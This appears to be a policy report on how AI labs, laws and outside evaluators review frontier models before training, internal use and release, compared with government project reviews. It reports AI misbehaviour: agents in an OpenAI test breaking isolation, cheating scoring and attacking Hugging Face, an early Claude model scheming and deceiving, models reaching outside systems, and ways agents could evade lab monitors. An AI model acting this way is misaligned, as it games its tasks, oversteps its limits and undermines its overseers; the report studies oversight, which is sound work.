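OpenAI also has gates that depend on what a model can do. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the company to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the "Critical" level needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which no earlier model had reached. It began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, without waiting for confirmation. That finding and the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards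 on smaller runs.

This is a stronger response than British reviewers usually got. In 2010 the National Audit Office found no red-rated project that had stopped because of a Gateway review. However, OpenAI itself had set the threshold, judged the evidence and would decide when the large run could start. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also called the original version of its framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

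OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers for each of three risk areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over a model. It treats the results of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it may treat the model as if it had.

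If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying the model. If the risk is acceptable, the company must record why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions could work like the Department of Energy's rules for reopening a decision, provided someone checks whether the conditions have occurred.

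Outside experts contribute to this justification only "as available and appropriate". OpenAI decides when their input is appropriate, and it can go ahead if no experts are available. A Norwegian ministry, by contrast, cannot skip the second external review for large projects within the scheme.

The framework also has limited reach before release. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade human oversight. The tiers for loss of control are still mostly exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier partly by being able to "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", so it might also hide this ability from the people trying to place it in a tier.

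#### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject this advice, so in the terms used for government projects, it is both the project owner and the approver. The advisory group may also check decisions as a model moves from research to release, but it is not automatically involved.

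The main internal check on OpenAI's leadership is the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under a 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes safety decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control after the company restructured.

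The committee can use its power only if employees tell it about problems, and Canada's Deputy Minister was short of that kind of information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as before. This is one side's account of a disputed event. If it is right, OpenAI may struggle to find people willing to write a frank dissent report.

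### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Much of it concerns Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers those dangers acceptable. The policy separates Anthropic's commitments from its recommendations for the industry as a whole.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe unknown faults are very unlikely. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or suddenly become more dangerous as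 they grow.

Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report covering several models, some of them unreleased, so the report is closer to regular assurance than to a gate. Anthropic does have a gate before internal deployment. The report describes a review that takes place before staff start using a model, and the company runs this review itself.

The August report includes an assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment argument. Claude may notice weak reasoning that people have missed, but it can't give an independent opinion on whether models like itself are hiding something.

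Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave outsiders a firmer role during 2026. As thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company promised in version 3.0 only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its reports. According to Anthropic, under version 3.2, from April, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review and must approve the reviewers the company selects. The trustees are outside the management and elect some of the company's directors.

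As in Norway, the body under review can't choose its reviewers alone, which makes it harder for Anthropic to pick friendly ones. But the reviewers only examine a report and can't approve or block a model.

Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Its August report lists the changes since the previous report, so readers can check whether a model passed the old threshold or only the new one.

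In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

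Anthropic's pause on general release costs it revenue, but does not by itself prevent it from training new models or using them internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

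### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on alert thresholds, which are test results suggesting that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, the lab draws up a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of several labs' policies, lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as the company bodies that then review and approve the plan.

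The September 2025 version of the framework also calls for a safety case review before the lab releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the lab extended this review to large-scale internal deployment.

The councils sit above the team building the model, so they have some distance from that team. They are still part of Google, which makes them more like the independent offices within the US Department of Energy than Norway's outside consultants. If the tests underestimate a model and fail to trigger an alert, the councils have no plan to review.

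### What the law requires

#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a gate set by law. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to go ahead with developing, offering or using one of the most capable models only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It must also send EU officials a report on the model. The code calls for independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer does not need them if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the developer looked properly for qualified evaluators and found none.

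This is stricter than "as available and appropriate", because the developer must look for evaluators and can't simply decide it doesn't need them. The second exception could still matter a lot while few outsiders have the skills.

Developers still approve their own models. Officials do not sign off in advance, although the Commission can later require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These measures would come too late for a model whose weights had already been published.

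According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. The company must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk.

#### California's transparency act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish information. CIO Dive summarises it as requiring model builders to disclose how they manage risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by reporting that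 it used none.

The act gives a lab's own gates some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. OpenAI's framework under the act is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so if the company released a model after finding that the risk was above its own acceptable level, it could be breaking the law as well as its policy.

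The act has some weaknesses. A fine of $1 million is small next to the cost of training a frontier model. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. And companies have some reason to write vague phrases like "as appropriate", because a lab with a vague framework has less to fear from the act than a lab with a precise one.

#### Illinois SB 315

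Illinois legislators chose an annual third-party audit in SB 315. An auditor can check whether a lab held the reviews it promised and acted on their findings. A lab could skip reviews, as some government projects in Britain and the Australian state of Victoria did, and a published framework would not reveal it.

An annual audit can't serve as a gate because a lab could train a model, use it internally and release it between two audits.

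### Proposals for shared limits

A lab that stops at its own gate may fall behind labs that continue. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed gates that all the leading labs would share. Under the plan described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the labs would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The limits would rise as people became more confident in the safety measures and as human abilities grew.

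OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. It has not settled where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass. It is also unclear who would judge the evidence. If each lab judged its own safeguards, the plan would standardise the timing of the gates but would not change who gives approval.

The shared limit would need a common measure of progress. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raise *e* to the result:

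**Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

A model's perplexity is 10 if it gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten, and falls to 4 if that probability rises to one in four. The measure suits an early gate because a lab can calculate it during pretraining, before the model can do much useful work. Labs can compare their scores only if they use the same text and count words in the same way.

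However, perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, so a limit on it could push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could keep its base model just short of the limit and then make it far more capable by training it on tasks.

Norway had a milder form of this problem with its cost threshold, which it lowered for digital projects. The labs could combine perplexity with tests of what a model can do after all its training. Those tests would be harder to standardise, and a model might detect that it is being tested.

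OpenAI and Anthropic also want governments to act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Amodei outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry.

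The table compares the existing arrangements with OpenAI's proposal. "Independent" means that someone outside the company makes the decision or carries out the review.

| Arrangement | What it is | Independent? | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run** | A gate, which OpenAI was still introducing in September 2026 | No, though auditors get access | Yes; each senior reviewer has a veto |
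| **OpenAI: moving from research to staff use** | A gate | No | Yes |
| **OpenAI: release** | A gate | Partly; outsiders test the most capable models, but the company decides | Yes; the nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a release |
| **Anthropic: review before internal deployment** | A gate | No | Yes, if the company acts on it |
| **Anthropic: Risk Reports** | Periodic assurance | Partly; the trustees can request an outside review | Not directly |
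| **Google DeepMind: alert thresholds** | A gate that depends on test results | No; Google's own councils decide | Yes, if the councils withhold approval |
| **EU code of practice** | A promise to hold a gate, plus a report to officials | Partly; outside evaluators, with exceptions | The developer can; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| **California's transparency act** | A duty to publish | No | No, but the state can fine a lab that breaks its own framework |
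| **Illinois SB 315** | An annual audit | Yes | Not directly |
| **OpenAI's shared limits** | A proposed gate | Undecided | Yes, if the labs adopted and enforced it |

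## What outside reviews of AI labs have found

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models remotely, shortly before release. In March 2026 they also began to examine labs' internal systems, and have since found previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI. These reviews were short and involved only one to three people each. None of the reviewers decided whether a model could move to its next stage.

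### Tests before release

In a typical test before release, evaluators send a model questions and tasks through an API, a software connection that doesn't show how the model works inside. Charnock and colleagues cite tests of this kind by METR and by SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them. Labs have sometimes supplied versions without the usual safeguards, which show what a model could do if the safeguards failed. But evaluators using an API can't see which of the lab's systems the model can reach, or whether anyone is monitoring it there.

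In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version or use it internally. Anthropic published this advice when it released a later version, and said it had largely fixed the problem in that version. Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

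Outsiders can't tell how often labs and evaluators publish their results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs usually share non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A lab can also substantially influence when a review happens, what it covers and what gets published. If no report appears, outsiders don't know whether the evaluators found nothing or the lab kept their findings private. California's disclosure rules should make the tests easier to count, but they won't necessarily reveal what the evaluators found.

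### Three reviews inside labs

METR has taken part in three reviews of labs' internal systems, two of them with Redwood Research. METR (2026) describes its work at Anthropic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of the system OpenAI uses to watch its AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates the attack on Hugging Face.

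| | Anthropic's monitoring and security | OpenAI's monitoring | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | One, from METR | Two, one each from METR and Redwood | Three, two from METR and one from Redwood |
| **Time** | Three weeks | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Six days on site |
| **Access** | Relevant internal systems and information, with staff to answer questions | Code, internal documents, the monitor's settings and about a dozen interviews | About 1,300 records of agents' work, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers |
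| **Main limits** | Only some of the systems | Only the monitoring in place by 21 July | No use of the main model involved and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| **Published** | March 2026 | October 2026 | August 2026 |

#### Anthropic

David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for ways that Anthropic's own AI agents could escape the company's monitoring and security controls. He found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. This is modest reassurance, because Rein was the only reviewer and examined only part of the system.

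One flaw made Anthropic much less likely to monitor some of its agents' activity. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Evaluators testing the model through an API would almost certainly have missed the flaw, because it was in the systems around the model.

#### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI uses an AI model to review its internal agents' actions and flag suspicious behaviour for people to check. Outside evaluators estimated how much of the agents' activity this monitor covered and looked for ways an agent might disable or evade it.

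*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) describes an outside review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluators estimated that between 75% and 94% of the agent activity from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. But when the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs, which a lab has particular reason to watch because the model's behaviour is still changing. The evaluators also found several ways to evade the monitor, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

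OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the patches. OpenAI had found some of the problems itself. Before the evaluators arrived, its staff had spotted a gap that left about 10% of eligible Codex activity unmonitored from May to July, and they fixed it during the review.

OpenAI has also changed how it monitors training. In August it made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as the newer Astra. Some changes were already in progress while the evaluators were on site, so it isn't clear how many the review prompted.

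The evaluators gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page internal report, so the company could start fixing the flaws right away. Its customers and regulators had to wait for the public version, which appeared on 22 October, just over ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had removed details of the most serious evasion from that version.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

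The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

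Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to put into production. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose filters against cyberattacks OpenAI had switched off for the test.

#### How the investigators worked

OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but invited them back twice because the data behind their early drafts had gaps. They first received about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, including some they had already seen, from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. Both return visits substantially improved their understanding, so a two-day review would have given a much poorer account.

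Many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose. Evaluators at other labs will face the same problem when they have more material than people can read, although they could reduce it by using a model from a different developer.

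The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about which models were involved, what they did and why. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes or how training had produced the behaviour. METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, and ideally to run experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes.

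OpenAI announced its main changes eight days before the investigators published their report, so outsiders can't tell how much the investigation influenced those changes. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work.

### Which earlier gate could have caught it

A review before release would have come too late. OpenAI did not plan to put the research model into production, so that model might never have had one. A release review of Sol would have given the company more information about the product with its filters on than about a test with some of them off.

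A gate before pretraining would probably have been too early, because reviewers would have had no model to examine. They could have asked how OpenAI planned to isolate and monitor its agents, but the details of the July test probably did not exist yet.

A review during reinforcement learning would have had a better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Reviewers who searched the training records in June could have found this and asked for better isolation before the next large experiment, but they would have had to know what to look for, because the monitor did not cover these runs. The safety documents that OpenAI now wants for each frontier run would give reviewers a fixed point at which to ask for training records.

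The most promising place for a gate was just before the test. OpenAI was about to run a huge number of agents, some for several days, with their cyberattack filters off. On 26 June, less than two weeks earlier, other agents had gained administrator access to the internal system that the test agents later used to communicate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research model was also running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A reviewer could have noticed the lack of monitoring without predicting the attack.

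In the three-factor model, much of the fault was therefore knowable before the test, and outsiders with access could probably have found it. It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted on a warning, because an approver who also underestimated the model might have dismissed it as too cautious.

OpenAI's current gates may not cover this point either, because a dangerous test can happen entirely within the research stage. The safety case for a training run might not cover a separate test of the model unless OpenAI wrote it to.

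Similar incidents have happened elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which internal models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of Meta's models reportedly did the same to another company. In all four cases, staff had set up the test environment incorrectly. An independent check of the network settings before each test might have prevented these incidents, and would be much easier than judging a model's goals. Labs run too many tests for outsiders to check them all, but reviewers could start with those in which a model has to attack something.

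### How independent the evaluators are

So far, evaluators have entered labs only by invitation. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly promised to host embedded evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Under a voluntary system, a lab can avoid the risk of embarrassing findings by refusing to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues warn that this risk could make labs less willing to take part or to give deep access.

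#### Who sets the scope

OpenAI has also decided much of what evaluators examine. It limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. In September, the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

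OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give evaluators more time. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether models try to undermine it in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement specifies the run.

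These terms still fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to give evaluators the access an employee would have, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that pledge. Restrictions can be justified, since an evaluator might leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. During the monitoring review, for example, the evaluators worked under escort on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises, which protected the company's information while still letting them read its code.

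#### Who pays

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, apart from computing credits. This removes the most obvious reason to please a lab, but evaluators still need access to do this kind of work, and one that embarrasses a lab may not be invited back.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the labs. The AI company Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI, which suggests some independence. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight than a review written mainly for them.

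The pool of reviewers is also small. Rein tested Anthropic's monitoring and then contributed to the review of OpenAI's system a few months later, so anything he tends to miss could go unnoticed at both companies. The same risk applies to the UK's busiest Gateway team leaders.

#### Who can redact

For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could state whether they thought OpenAI had cut anything important without agreeing on how to describe the cut. This gave readers some warning of gaps.

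Apollo has somewhat stronger terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but if an employee described a problem that had left no record, OpenAI could prevent Apollo from publishing it.

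OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw an attacker could use, and a deadline would stop a slow repair from delaying the report indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues mention that contracts could let a lab withdraw before publication. A lab with that right could publish favourable reviews and withdraw from the rest, which would make the published record almost useless as evidence of safety.

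#### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has endorsed embedded assessments and proposed minimum conditions to make them credible. Building on this and other proposals, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get access to any information they request unless the lab gives a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would have the final say over their reports, except that the lab could remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The lab would then publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. The US Energy Secretary has a similar duty to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publicly, but the lab's duty would not be legally binding.

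Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the relationship between evaluators and labs. They want evaluators to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contracts that stop labs from picking a reviewer likely to be lenient. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, in either direction. Under a comparable rule in US banking, some senior examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Several of the group work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties, but their employers could gain work from more auditing.

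The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much auditors can establish without relying on the company's word. In January 2026 it placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and recommended the next level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but this is not yet technically possible. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts it gave them, but had to rely partly on the company's assurance that it had not.

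## Which features would carry over to AI labs

The evaluators who found weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI had no say over what either lab did next. Government schemes give reviewers influence in several ways, but a method that works for railways may not work for a model that a lab trains in a few weeks. The table lists eight features of those schemes, with a verdict on whether each would carry over to AI labs.

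| Feature | Verdict | Main point for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Funding released at the gate** | Needs change | Computing power and access permissions take the place of money |
| **Independent choice and payment of the reviewer** | Carries over | Qualified reviewers are scarce |
| **Report goes to the approver** | Carries over | The approver must not be the project's own leader |
| **Duty to act or explain publicly** | Needs change | Answers must come within days |
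| **Published colour ratings** | Does not carry over | Findings and forecasts would tell outsiders more |
| **Exemption for a good record** | Does not carry over for serious dangers | Too few releases to establish a record |
| **Event-triggered reviews** | Carries over | Matters more than in government, because models change quickly |
| **Comparison with past projects** | Needs change | Compare the lab's forecasts with its results |

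### Funds and computing power

Control of money has made organisations take reviewers seriously. British departments became more disciplined once the Treasury wanted a review before each funding decision, and the designers of the Los Alamos laboratory changed their plans while Congress was limiting the project's budget. AI labs have no equivalent of the Treasury, and get their money from customers and investors, who may prefer a faster release.

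However, every lab depends on computing power. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that governments could let a company gather enough advanced chips for a frontier training run only if it accepts oversight. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

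This scheme would need new laws. In the meantime, a lab's board could release computing power to a project in instalments, with a gate before each one. Some labs might first have to keep better records of their internal use of computing power. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that developers differ in how thoroughly they track it.

Withholding chips would not stop every dangerous step, because a lab needs little extra computing power to give a finished model access to its source code. For decisions like that, the approver should control the model's permissions.

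### The reviewer and the report

The firm that reviewed Canada's Phoenix pay system under the project's control said the system was ready, but the firm hired by a central body did not. One case can't prove that the firms disagreed because of who they worked for, but a lab has at least as much reason as a ministry to prefer a friendly reviewer.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, labs could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign reviewers from a pool, much as Norway's Ministry of Finance hires a pool of consultants. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.

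The shortage of reviewers would be easier to manage at a gate before pretraining than at later gates. Belfield argued in 2024 that regulation of frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies, and that companies carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. That would mean at most about 20 reviews a year before pretraining, compared with the 129 Gateway reviews the UK held in 2011-12. Later gates would come more often, and their reviewers would need rarer skills.

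Rotating reviewers between labs would help keep them independent, but it takes more people. Where there are too few to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the reviewers' colleagues outside the lab periodically check the findings.

Sending the report straight to the approver takes almost no resources. It might have helped with Phoenix and before the Challenger launch, when warnings never reached the most senior decision-makers. METR's public report on its first review at Anthropic describes no formal route for escalating a finding. Anthropic fixed one serious monitoring bug within 24 hours, but it isn't clear what METR could have done if the company had refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend telling a named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body, and finally, in exceptional cases, a government body.

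The review report will have little effect if the approver is also the person who wants the project to go ahead. At OpenAI, the board's safety committee would be a better approver than management. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general require its directors to consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they make safety decisions.

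Reviewers also need to hear from staff who are afraid to speak openly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a possible US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Under these rules, a worried employee could remain anonymous while someone else argued the case before a panel. The proposal is based on a process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, consider a technical disagreement. The employee can appeal.

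### Public answers and ratings

The US Energy Secretary has 45 days or more to answer the nuclear safety board publicly, and a lab could finish a training run in that time. The approver at a lab should therefore answer the reviewers in writing before the project continues, and publish the answer later without details that would help an attacker. If the approver does not answer, the project should wait, unlike at the Department of Energy, which has let promised safety work run late without having to stop anything.

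OpenAI has accepted part of this duty. According to 卜, its guidelines call for it to publish its conclusions and operational changes after investigating a serious case of misalignment. If the duty also covered warnings that the approver overruled, outsiders could judge the decision whether or not harm followed.

Coloured ratings are less useful. Nobody has established how well Britain's ratings predict results. A single colour would also hide too much about an AI model, which might be safe against one kind of misuse but dangerous in another way. And a lab could advertise a green rating.

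Outsiders already grade labs' safety policies in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each policy against weighted criteria. One policy scored 0% on whether it set numerical targets for its deployment safeguards and 25% on whether it justified its thresholds with a model of the risk. Such scores help readers compare what labs promise, but they do not measure whether a lab keeps its promises or whether its latest model is safe.

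Reviewers could instead publish forecasts that anyone can check later, as Norway's consultants do for costs. For example, they might estimate a 30% chance that someone will bypass a model's main safeguards within three months of release. Outsiders could judge little from one forecast, but after dozens they could see whether the reviewers tended to underestimate or overestimate the risks.

### Exemptions and triggers

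The US Department of Energy exempts offices with a good three-year record from some reviews. An AI lab could not build an equivalent safety record in that time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, three years would include about ten releases. If each release had a 26% chance of causing serious harm, a lab would still have about a 5% chance of making ten releases in a row without serious harm. Ten safe releases are therefore weak evidence that the eleventh will be safe, especially since it will probably be more capable. A good record could justify lighter review of small updates, but not lighter review of serious dangers.

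A lab needs reviews triggered by events more than a government project does. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A review before internal use could not have relied on the new tests, because they were written in response to those failures.

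Growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, could trigger a review. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests after each twofold increase, Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. Under these rules, a hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. New abilities can appear between rounds, so labs also need triggers based on what the model does.

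Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. For instance, if reviewers approved a test because its agents could not reach the internet, their approval would lapse when an engineer changed the network settings. Where possible, the lab's systems should alert the reviewers directly, so the reviewers do not have to rely on staff to report the change.

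### Comparison with past projects

Reviewers of AI models have few past models to study, but they can check how well the lab has predicted its own results. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that labs use scaling laws to predict which danger thresholds a model will cross. Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's performance and factors such as the computing power used to train it. Reviewers could keep a copy of the lab's predictions and compare them with the test results. If the lab had underestimated its last three models, reviewers could ask for stronger safeguards than its latest forecast seemed to require.

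Sharing data between labs would provide more cases. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all answered a detailed METR questionnaire on their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring. The labs would need to measure their models in similar ways before anyone could calculate an average error from their answers.

### Speed, competition and irreversible harm

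A lab could not wait as long for reviewers as British projects do, but much of a safety review can be done before the model is finished. Campos and colleagues argue that most risk work should come before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. During training, the lab would still need to measure the model, check its safeguards and search for unexpected dangers. Evaluators can also test saved checkpoints while training continues, so these tests need not delay a release.

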